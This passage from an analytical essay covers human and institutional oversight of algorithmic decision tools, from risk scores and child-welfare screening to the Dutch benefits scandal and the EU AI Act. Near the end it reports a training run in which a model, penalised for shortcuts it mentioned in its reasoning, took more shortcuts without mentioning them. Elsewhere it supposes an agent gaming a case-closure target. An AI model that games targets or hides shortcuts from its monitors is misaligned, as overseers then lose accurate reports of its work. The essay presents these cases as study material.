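*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports similar results for sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. The working-paper version adds that judges seemed to use the scores less over time and were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy, so accuracy measures can't settle whether the judges were right to be lenient, even though their leniency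 looks like an error to anyone who cares only about predicting crime.

Judges can also use a score to justify a decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to support punitive measures. Citing a score helped them reconcile heavy caseloads, their legal duties and public scrutiny. A court could look for this by comparing how often judges mention the score in strict and lenient decisions.

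Researchers disagree about whether the Kentucky tool widened racial gaps. Stevenson found no effect, according to Green and Chen. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Alex Albright that found that the gap widened for two reasons. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated black and white defendants alike. Comparing defendants with equal scores before the same judge would separate the two causes.

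### Call workers and a faulty score

In August 2016 the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The workers decide which reports to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

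A software fault then replaced some of the model's input data with zeros, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. Researchers could never have deliberately shown workers false scores about real children, but De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the fault's effects by recalculating the scores from the correct data.

The workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

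The operators were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it because of the fault. They were better still at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

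These results are encouraging but have limits. The 57% rate for wrongly labelled reports is still above the overall 45%, so the label may have drawn some families into investigations they did not need. Below the highest scores, the workers showed no clear ability to spot scores that were too high. Nobody knows how many closed reports should have led to services, because no one investigated them.

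De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database. They had learned the job before the score existed, so it is uncertain whether people hired later would do as well. They were also free to disagree with the tool, which gave them a little of the responsible autonomy that the composite miners had.

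The workers do not seem to have realised that the software was faulty. They made better decisions in individual cases while the fault kept producing bad scores, and better corrections gave people less reason to look for the fault. The county eventually fixed it, but the study does not trace the repair to the overrides. The episode therefore shows operators adapting to a tool, which is only half of the mutual adjustment that De Unánue and Sobrino's system claim requires.

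In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among other child-welfare workers and found that these workers noticed extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. In such an office, making the middle scores more accurate would raise the model's average accuracy but change few decisions.

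### When overrides improve decisions

The call workers improved on the tool's predictions, while the online participants made them worse. Probably the most important difference was that the call workers had the call and the correct records, while the participants had almost no information that the model had not already used. The errors also differed in whether anyone could check them. Someone with the right file can catch a zero in place of a long family history, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will miss a court date next month.

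In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Measured against the better of the two, these teams tended to lose when making decisions and did better when creating content. They gained where people alone beat the AI and lost where the AI alone beat people. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make it harder for people to improve on its decisions unless they have information the AI lacks.

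An operator with good information also needs time to use it and permission to disagree with the model. She needs to find out later whether her overrides were right, or she will repeat the bad ones as confidently as the good ones. Legislators who require human oversight of automated decisions take much of this for granted. In Zacatecas a prosecutor can call the victim, which the model can't do, and she is free to ignore the list. But if the office doesn't record why she passed over a file, it won't know whether she made an informed decision or ran out of time.

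Feedback cannot resolve overrides that operators make because their aim differs from the one the model was built for. It can show a judge that she predicts reoffending poorly, but whether she should be lenient with a 19-year-old is a question for legislators and courts.

### Explanations tested in use

A common proposal for improving overrides is to show operators why the model gave a score. Explanation methods usually list the inputs that raised or lowered the score most. In principle, a call worker who saw "no earlier referrals" on the list could have noticed that the entry was false.

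In 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues tested several of these explanation methods for detecting fraud in online purchases. An earlier experiment had found benefits in a simplified version of the task. Under conditions closer to the real job, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. De Unánue and Sobrino cite this as direct support for their thesis that an explanation is good only if it leads people to make better decisions. The result supports testing explanations in realistic work, but one task isn't enough to show that they are useless everywhere.

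Explanations can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of inputs might have helped the Allegheny workers find the fault, but might equally have persuaded them to stop checking the original records. People may also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes an English programme to prevent falls among older people. Staff there used the list of important inputs to guess which services a person would need, but no service could change those inputs. The model used them because they helped to predict falls, whether or not they caused them.

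### Working around the tool and changing the record

Some operators never get a score to accept or reject. Beede and colleagues observed nurses in Thai clinics who used a deep-learning system to screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Many clinics had no room they could darken, which lowered the quality of the photographs. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. A rejected image could mean a trip to a distant hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the trip would be unnecessary. An accuracy figure based only on accepted images would leave out all of these patients.

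The nurses were protecting their patients, and people often have good reasons for a workaround. Reinmund and colleagues spent over 100 hours observing the English programme, reviewed 22 long-running studies of similar tools, and held workshops with 15 practitioners. In one of the studies they reviewed, clinicians seldom saw the medical histories a tool generated, because the nurses meant to print and deliver them had no time. In another, care workers had to collect and enter a lot of extra data to keep the tool running, which resembles the made work at the conventional coal face.

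A tool also gives staff reasons to change what they write down. If a high score brings a client help, a worker who wants to help may exaggerate an entry to raise the score, and if a high score means more work for her, she may leave something out. Zacatecas prosecutors might be able to move a file up the list by adding trivial notes, although no one has reported this. The office could check whether entries become more frequent just before the weekly scoring and whether those entries lead to any further step in the case.

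Records can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Reinmund and colleagues mention a hospital that introduced a version of a blood test with a different sensitivity while it was installing a system to warn of patients' deterioration. The same reading then meant something different, although nobody had changed how they responded to the model. Before accusing staff of manipulation, an office should check whether a form, a test or a definition changed at the same time.

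### Detection rates after doctors got used to AI

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people no longer practise because a tool does the work. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, had a lower adenoma detection rate in the second period. This rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval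 1.6 to 10.5).

According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, once the centres had the software they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without AI, so doctors are unlikely to have kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths. But comparing two periods can't rule out changes in the patients or the season, and centres that never adopted AI would have been a useful control group. Detection rates also fell more in centres where they had started higher. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but an unusually high starting rate would tend to fall anyway if it was partly due to chance.

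Other studies suggest that AI can build doctors' skills rather than weaken them. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures in their own colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. These findings and the evidence of deskilling could both be right if beginners learn where to look from the AI's marks, while experienced doctors start to search less carefully. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) chose the right comparison for this question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience.

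Even if the Polish result is correct, a hospital could still gain from the software. Randomised trials consistently find higher detection rates with AI, as *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports. Suppose the software adds 8 percentage points when it is on, and its use costs 6 points when it is off. A hospital that uses it for a share s of procedures changes its overall detection rate by

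8s − 6(1 − s)

This is positive once s is above about 43%. A hospital that uses the software almost all the time does better overall, but it comes to depend on the software and will do worse than before whenever the software breaks down. Most trials compare procedures with AI to procedures without it, so they would miss this harm, and might overstate the benefit if the doctors in the comparison group had already lost some skill.

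### AI agents as operators

Some operators are now AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. A prosecutor's office could have an AI agent read the weekly list, check the files and draft referrals. The studies above all observed people, so their findings apply to such an agent only if the causes of the behaviour they observed also apply to it.

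Causes that depend on information probably carry over to AI agents. An agent that sees both a defendant's convictions and a score based on them could count the convictions twice, as the online participants did. An agent would also need information the model didn't have to correct a faulty score. In place of the Allegheny workers, an agent that read only the data supplied to the model would have seen the same false zeros, while one that listened to the call and searched the original database might have caught some of the errors.

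Causes that depend on a career or a working life apply less to AI agents, which have no elections to worry about and do not get tired at the end of a shift. An agent can still have something like an incentive, because its instructions and training give it goals. If an office told it to raise the number of "finalised" files, the agent might find that early transfers were the easiest way, just as a prosecutor with the same target might.

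Deskilling would affect the people who work with an AI agent more than it would affect the agent, because a fixed model does not lose skills through lack of practice. The staff who used to read case files will get less practice, yet they are expected to notice the model's mistakes. Recruits who never did this work will lack the experience that probably helped the Allegheny workers.

A group of people makes more varied mistakes than many copies of one AI agent. Judges differ widely in how closely they follow a risk score, which is unfair to defendants but also means that some judges will disregard a bad score. Identical AI agents with the same instructions would treat similar cases more alike, but if one followed a bad score, the others probably would too. They could also process thousands of files before a weekly spot check found the problem.

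The influence of a score is much easier to measure in AI agents than in people. Green and Chen needed separate groups of people because nobody can forget a score after seeing it. An office can give one copy of an AI agent a file with the score and another copy the same file without it, then repeat the test with a deliberately false score. If it uses old cases, the answers can't hurt anyone. The office would have to test again after every software update, because a new version can change every copy's behaviour at once, whereas the judges in Kentucky returned to their old habits gradually.

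## How institutions and oversight act as parts of the system

A check on a data product, such as an office testing its AI agents after every software update, is of little use unless somebody reads the results and has the authority to withdraw a faulty version. De Unánue and Sobrino write that governance "cannot be a one-time certification", because a deployed model keeps changing the conditions under which it was approved. They want an institution to oversee the model for as long as people use it, and they count the overseers as part of the system.

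### Four parts of an oversight loop

Engineers describe this kind of oversight as a feedback loop. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) gives the example of a hospital tool that ranks patients by urgency. The hospital limits how far the rate of missed urgent cases may differ between groups of patients. Software tracks this gap, and if it exceeds the limit, a governance body intervenes or the engineers restore an earlier version of the tool.

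Such a loop needs an aim, a sensor, a decision and the power to act. The table shows these four parts for the weekly list in Zacatecas; the aim is assumed.

| Part | In Zacatecas | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Resolve more files without neglecting serious crimes | Managers set a target only for the number of files |
| Sensor | Spot checks, audits and closure figures | The figures rise because of hasty transfers |
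| Decision | Managers compare the figures with the aim | Each manager assumes that another is doing it |
| Power to act | The attorney general can change or stop the list | The people who notice a problem cannot reach him |

If one part of oversight is missing, the others can't make up for it. The Allegheny call workers' corrections could have revealed problems, but as far as the study shows, nobody added them up or used them to make decisions.

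### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game in which player D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

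| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants an *a*, he can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But if he can only play α, D decides the outcome.

Ashby then considers any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep getting the same outcome, R has to use a new column for every row. Once he has used them all, the next row forces a new outcome on him. Therefore:

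number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With nine disturbances and three responses, R can't reduce the number of outcomes below three. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety", and this result is his law of requisite variety. The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could refute it, but it applies to an office only if the office meets its assumptions.

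Offices can often use one response against several disturbances. Suppose the Zacatecas list goes wrong because of a software fault, a change in the crime categories or prosecutors who pad the log. In each case, the attorney general can withdraw the list and the office goes back to its old workflow. The table above does not allow one response to produce the same outcome against all three disturbances. Ashby covers this with an extension in which each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, making the minimum number of outcomes k times smaller. He compares such passive defences to a tortoise's shell, which protects against both blows and bites. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry, objects that a bacterium survives in complicated surroundings with only two actions, increasing or reducing its random movement. The extension answers at least part of that objection.

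Withdrawing the list also removes any benefit it provided, and helps only if the old workflow was acceptable. A more precise response requires more options. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, illustrates this with psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did not give them finer control. Similarly, a monitoring screen with forty measures of fairness adds little if managers can only keep the model or remove it.

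### Beer's alarm channel

De Unánue and Sobrino cite Ashby for the homeostat, a machine built to stay within workable limits rather than to find the best possible state. They don't use Ashby's law themselves, but for governance they rely on Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who built his model of organisations on it.

A minister or chief executive can't take in everything that happens below, so somebody has to summarise it, and the summary may leave out what matters most. Beer's *Brain of the Firm* notes that British ministers continually complain in their memoirs of civil servants who filter what reaches them. His remedy is an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It works like pain, which makes a person stop before she knows its cause, or like a fail-safe device, which shuts down a plant when a critical measure passes its limit, without any diagnosis.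 *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link* (Graves, 2018) explains that in an organisation such alerts move up from level to level, usually after a set time, so managers who haven't fixed a problem by then can no longer keep it from the level above.

De Unánue and Sobrino want a similar alarm for when a model's performance drops, or when circumstances change so much that its original objectives no longer fit. They leave open what to measure, where to set the threshold and who should receive the alarm, and most of the difficulty lies in those choices.

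Suppose the Zacatecas office raised an alarm whenever precision at 300 fell below 0.6. Because of the wait for labels, the alarm would come at least six months late. It could also miss the worst problems, because hasty transfers could push precision up while victims got worse service. A better alarm would also track something that hasty transfers make worse, such as the number of files the receiving unit sends back.

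Adding alarms can weaken oversight, because staff soon learn to ignore them if false alarms are frequent. If an office monitors 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, it will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Leveson's method and one decision

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a more systematic way to find missing feedback, called system safety, which has a long record in aviation and spaceflight. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, explain its central idea, that accidents can result from how components interact, even when each works as intended. Safety is therefore a problem of control. Legislators set limits for regulators, regulators for managers and managers for operators, and people at each level need to know whether those below are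 keeping to the limits.

To keep a process safe, anyone in this structure needs a clear goal with clear limits, a way to act, an accurate understanding of the process, and up-to-date information about its state. An analyst begins with the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, and then checks each decision in it against the four ways Leveson says a decision can be unsafe.

In Zacatecas, one such decision is whether to close an old file because the legal time limit for prosecution has passed. The model helps by listing the files least likely to finish. The harm to prevent is a victim losing a prosecution that was still possible.

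| How the decision could be unsafe | Example | Feedback that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | An expired file stays open and takes up staff time | A yearly count of expired files still open |
| Somebody takes a harmful action | The reviewer closes a file whose offence has a longer limit | A second lawyer's check of a random sample |
| The timing or order is wrong | The reviewer closes the file before telling the victim | The dates of the notice and the closure |
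| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | Staff keep using an old table of time limits after the law changes | A notice from the legal department, with confirmation that staff received it |

The database doesn't record the exact offence, so the reviewer can't tell from it which time limit applies. And once she has closed a file, she probably won't hear about a mistake unless the victim complains, which is unlikely if the victim has heard nothing for years. Requiring anyone who closes a file to first read the offence in the paper record and notify the victim would fix both problems.

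This rule would still be needed if the predictions were better. The model predicts that a file won't finish, and it can be right about a strong case because the office has neglected it. If the reviewer takes the low score as a sign that the case is no longer viable, an accurate prediction leads to a wrongful closure.

The method lists possible failures but does not estimate how likely each one is. This is partly deliberate, since system safety treats some hazards as too hard to quantify and prioritises fixing them over measuring them. But an office that has the resources for only two of the four checks in the table will need another basis for choosing between them.

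### What Dutch officials said about risk

Delfos and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used Leveson's ideas to study machine learning in the Dutch public sector. They interviewed 12 professionals from ten organisations. Half worked for bodies that use machine learning, and the other half for agencies that supervise its use. The researchers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, then sorted the answers into categories drawn largely from Leveson's theory.

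The answers fell into five groups: complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and complicated systems. Many of the problems arose at the boundaries between organisations. In one case, a citizen kept suffering wrong decisions until officials from all the bodies involved met and discovered that the agency receiving the data interpreted it differently from the agency that had issued it. Another interviewee warned that when responsibilities overlap, people tend to assume that things "will probably be all right" because they know a colleague is also responsible.

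Delfos and colleagues also found four parts of the theory that nobody had mentioned: explicit safety goals and limits, attention to wider causes when designing a system, a worked-out control structure, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk as people forget why a safeguard exists. They report that parliament made the Dutch Data Protection Authority the country's "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal mandate. In terms of the loop, the authority received an aim but no new power to act. Some interviewees also described citizens as controllers, but citizens currently meet none of the four conditions for control.

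The study is a good source of examples but a weak test of the theory. Delfos and colleagues say that observations which contradict or fail to support systems theory would count against their hypothesis. But when interviewees didn't mention parts of the theory, the researchers concluded that practitioners should pay more attention to those parts. The interviewees might have raised some of the missing themes if asked about them. One interviewee also described an organisation that used a model with very low accuracy, which an ordinary test of the model would catch.

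### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The best-known failure of Dutch oversight began with the tax office's strict reading of the law on childcare allowances. Since 2005, the office has paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. The office treated the entitlement as all or nothing. If childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered 90% of it, a parent who could prove payments of only €9,900 had to return the full €9,000. She would have owed €90 if the office had recalculated the allowance on the payments she could prove.

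In April 2013, television news revealed that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits with false registrations, and politicians demanded a crackdown. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the extra work against fraud had to pay for itself out of the money recovered. This gave the benefits office a reason to reclaim as much as possible, but it had no target for avoiding reclaiming money wrongly.

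The office also introduced a risk model in 2013. It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and caseworkers reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty reports that the caseworkers were not shown the reasons for a score. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

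Other families got into trouble without the model being involved. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax office, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in late 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents in August 2017, but he could only recommend a remedy.

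Parents who went to court fared no better for years. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 23, 2019, when it ruled that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount. In a review of its own decisions published in 2021, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on January 15, 2021. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

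Testing the risk model alone would have caught some of this, because nationality was on its list of inputs. An accuracy test might have missed the problem, because if officials had been more suspicious of foreign applicants in the past, nationality would have helped the model match their judgements. No test of the model could have helped the Eindhoven parents, because a fraud team had picked them out, or changed what happened to a family after a caseworker found a missing payment. Even if the model had flagged only real errors, families would still have faced demands for €9,000 over a gap of €100.

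The scandal also provides better evidence of mutual adjustment than anything on record in Zacatecas. Politicians responded to fraud, officials responded to the politicians' demands, and the court and the government eventually responded to the harm. But nearly all of this adjustment was between people. It is unclear whether retraining on the office's harsh decisions made the model's scores harsher, and Delfos and colleagues say that recent Dutch policy scandals are not necessarily about machine learning. The history is therefore stronger evidence that institutions adapt to one another than that the model was part of the same process.

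### Rules that change what they govern

Overseers who try to correct a problem can make it harder to see. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that developers and institutions respond strategically to regulation, so compliance can rise while the harm moves to where fewer people are looking. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, although it would have looked like an improvement to an engineer who read only the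 reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The penalty damaged the sensor, and penalties can have a similar effect among people, although for different reasons. One of the Dutch interviewees said that organisations that try hard to be transparent get punished the most, and that fear of this keeps others from sharing their experience. A regulator that fines every reported error may soon receive fewer reports, even if just as many errors occur.

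The problem is visible in Google's figures because they include shortcuts the model didn't mention. A prosecutor's office could get a similar figure if auditors checked a random sample of files, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. If reports fall by half but the auditors find as many errors as before, the rule has changed how much people report. If the auditors also find fewer errors, the work has probably improved.

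This is one of the better arguments for counting rules as part of the system, but it shows only feedback unless the overseers change the rule because of the response.

### Approval once and duties that continue

De Unánue and Sobrino criticise current regulation for focusing on audits before deployment, which capture only one moment in a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the European Union's AI Act, which, for uses it classes as high-risk, combines approval in advance with duties that last as long as the system is in use. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

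| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the system meets the Act's requirements | Provider | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification |
| Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system | Deployer | During use |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer | During use |
| Collect and analyse data on performance | Provider | Throughout the system's life |
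| Report serious incidents | Provider | Normally within 15 days of learning of them |

Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Designers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act already recognises feedback, since it requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

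Most of these duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and public benefits. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had taken effect on August 2.

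If Zacatecas were in the EU, the prosecutor's model for women at risk of renewed violence would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers police and prosecution tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The weekly list of files is a less obvious case. If it did count, the engineers could retrain the model without a new approval, as long as they had described the planned changes in the original approval. This avoids a full assessment for every retraining, which would be impractical, but it means that any later problems have to be caught through the Act's continuing duties.

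Those duties mostly concern the technical system. A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system, and must update the assessment if circumstances change. It doesn't have to compare the results with its earlier practice, which De Unánue and Sobrino recommend, or reconsider whether the objective was right. In the Dutch case, the Act would probably have exposed the use of nationality, but a court would still have had to correct the all-or-nothing reading.

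### Acting early and adapting later

Kolt and colleagues credit the Act with real progress in giving regulators information, but point out that somebody still has to decide what the information means and whether to act on it. They make three proposals based on experience with pandemics, climate policy and other complex systems.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale. If harm spreads from system to system, waiting for complete evidence may mean acting too late, much as closing a border achieves little once a disease is widespread. They also think automated oversight may become necessary, despite its faults, because human reviewers can't keep up with very large numbers of automated decisions.

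Kolt and colleagues also want adaptive governance, in which regulators revise their rules as they learn more but keep the same overall goals. Many existing frameworks can change, but they don't specify what evidence should prompt a change. The AI Act, for example, doesn't make clear what the EU would have to learn before it added a use to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues consider this open-endedness an advantage on balance, because nobody can anticipate every contingency.

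Finally, they propose lower thresholds of evidence for risks that could spread quickly, because delay multiplies the damage while the cost of early safeguards often grows by a steady amount. Suppose the damage starts at €1 million and doubles every month, and a safeguard costs €1 million a month. Waiting six months for better evidence saves €6 million on the safeguard but lets the damage grow to €64 million. If the damage instead grows by €1 million a month, it reaches only €7 million, and there is much less reason to act before the evidence improves.

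The proposal to act early is therefore stronger for a trading tool that thousands of firms use than for a list in one prosecutor's office, where mistakes don't double every month. Its strength also depends on which harm the authorities are trying to prevent. After the Bulgarian fraud, Dutch officials acted quickly and on a large scale, with incomplete evidence. They were trying to protect public money, and parents were harmed as a result. Kolt and colleagues would want a system to revise its rules as evidence came in, which the Dutch system failed to do, so their proposals are safest when adopted together.

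### Whether anyone can judge the system from inside

If courts, auditors and legislators are part of the system, there may be nobody outside it to judge it. The Council of State was formally independent, yet for years it upheld the practice it was supposed to check. Emery kept regulative institutions out of the sociotechnical unit, which would avoid this problem but leave the court's part in the scandal unexplained.

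One reply is that a judge can influence an office, and respond to it, without depending on it, provided she has her own sources of information, a secure position and the power to act. By this standard, it matters that the attorney general and another member of his office co-wrote the Zacatecas study. Their involvement was not improper, and outsiders could hardly have built the list without the office's help. But the results of the planned trial would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the list analysed them, using a plan published in advance.

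A different reply is that the system has no fixed boundary. Beer regarded the boundaries of any such system as arbitrary, and Delfos and colleagues let the analyst choose them, as long as they include everything the designer controls. A researcher could then include a court when asking how the list affects defendants and exclude it when asking whether the list is lawful. This solves the problem but somewhat weakens De Unánue and Sobrino's account, because their phrase "single complex adaptive system" suggests that there is one correct boundary.

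The remaining question is who checks the last overseer. When Beer advised the Chilean government in the early 1970s, he assumed that the highest level in his model was President Salvador Allende, but Allende told him it was the people. By Ashby's law, however, an election gives the people only limited control, since one vote every few years has to cover every issue at once. For example, the Dutch prime minister's party won the general election two months after his government resigned.

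Overseers who check one another may do better than a single chain of command. In the Netherlands, journalists, a few members of parliament, the ombudsman and a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents each held part of the evidence, and together they forced a correction that the formal hierarchy had failed to make. The court changed its position more than five years after the first payments were stopped.

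### Whether responsibility blurs

When a parliamentary report criticises ministers, officials, legislators and judges, each can say the others were responsible. System safety seems to encourage this, because its supporters discourage blame. They argue that people who fear punishment hide mistakes that others could learn from. Delfos and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between safety and accountability.

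Leveson's four conditions help to distinguish contributing to an outcome from how far someone was responsible for it, because they direct attention to what each person knew and could have done. A Dutch caseworker with an unexplained score knew little and could not change the all-or-nothing policy. Palmen knew more and used the channel she had. From March 2017 her superiors had both her advice and the power to act on it. The judges could change how the law was read and had years of cases in front of them. One interviewee told the Delft researchers that whoever is responsible should have had a chance to prevent the accident.

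De Unánue and Sobrino, less precisely, leave the choices to "the stakeholder", while data scientists set out the options and their consequences. But the attorney general, the prosecutors, the victims and the suspects all have a stake in the Zacatecas list, and they want different things from it. In the Dutch crackdown, which largely followed this division of labour, elected politicians chose the objective and the parents had no say in it. The division also understates the responsibility of technical staff, because someone had to put nationality into the model.

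An office can check whether responsibility has become unclear by writing down who may change the definition of "finalised", who must respond to an alarm, who can stop the list and where a victim can appeal. Each duty should have one person's name beside it, and that person should know the duty is theirs.

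## What system-level evaluation finds that model tests miss

Whoever has the power to stop the Zacatecas list needs to know whether it does any good. The office's records can show how well the model predicts, but not what would have happened to the same files without it. System-level evaluation is an attempt to find that out by measuring what changes when a data product replaces current practice.

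### Six tests in order

The tests below run from those that show least about benefit to those that show most.

| Test | Question it answers | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Does the model match the recorded answers for cases it has not seen? | The recorded answers may be wrong, or the old cases may differ from new ones |
| Later data | Does it still match them as time passes? | The records come from a time when nobody acted on the model |
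| Silent running beside current practice | Which live cases would the model pick, and which do staff pick? | Nobody acts on the model's picks, so their effect stays unknown |
| Trials with operators | Do people decide better when they see the output? | Volunteers in a test may behave differently from staff at work |
| Randomised or staggered deployment | Do outcomes improve compared with current practice? | The groups may affect each other, or be too small to show a difference |
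| Continuing measurement | Does the improvement last? | Once everybody uses the model, there is no comparison group |

In silent running, the model scores live cases but staff never see the scores. Engineers can find, for example, that half the inputs arrive a day too late to use, which a test on completed records would miss. In staggered deployment, offices start using the model on different dates, ideally in random order, and the late starters serve as the comparison group for the early ones. Staggered deployment suits an institution that has already decided to give everyone the tool.

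Earlier tests are necessary even when a system passes a later one. Managers also need them when a randomised trial finds no improvement, to learn whether the model was inaccurate, staff ignored it, or staff acted on it but their help didn't work.

### How an accurate list can add very little

At a precision of 0.74, a list of 300 files holds 222 that finish within six months. Suppose that 210 of these would have finished even if nobody had seen the list. The 210 is an invented figure, because no one has measured the real one. The list then adds 12 finished files:

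benefit = files that finish with the list − files that would have finished without it = 222 − 210 = 12

A second list, also invented, has a precision of only 0.40. It holds 120 files that finish, and 60 of them would have finished anyway, so the list adds 60. An engineer who chose between the two lists by precision could pick the one with a fifth of the benefit.

The published figure of 0.74 is even weaker evidence of benefit than the example suggests. It comes from tests on past dates, when prosecutors were apparently working without the list, so the 220 or so files that finished did so unaided. Had prosecutors used the list, at most about 80 more of its files could have finished within six months, and the only other possible gain was that some files would have finished sooner. A model that selects the files most likely to finish will tend to select those that need the least help.

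Sobrino and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on past data cannot establish whether the list is useful in practice, so they planned a trial. With two groups of about 1,800, they would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 74% in the share of files that finish. They would probably miss a smaller effect.

The trial could also improve the list. Nobody sees the same file both with and without priority, so the existing records have no label for how much difference attention makes. Trial data would let the engineers compare prioritised and ordinary files of each type, then rank new files by the expected gain from attention.

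### Current practice as the standard

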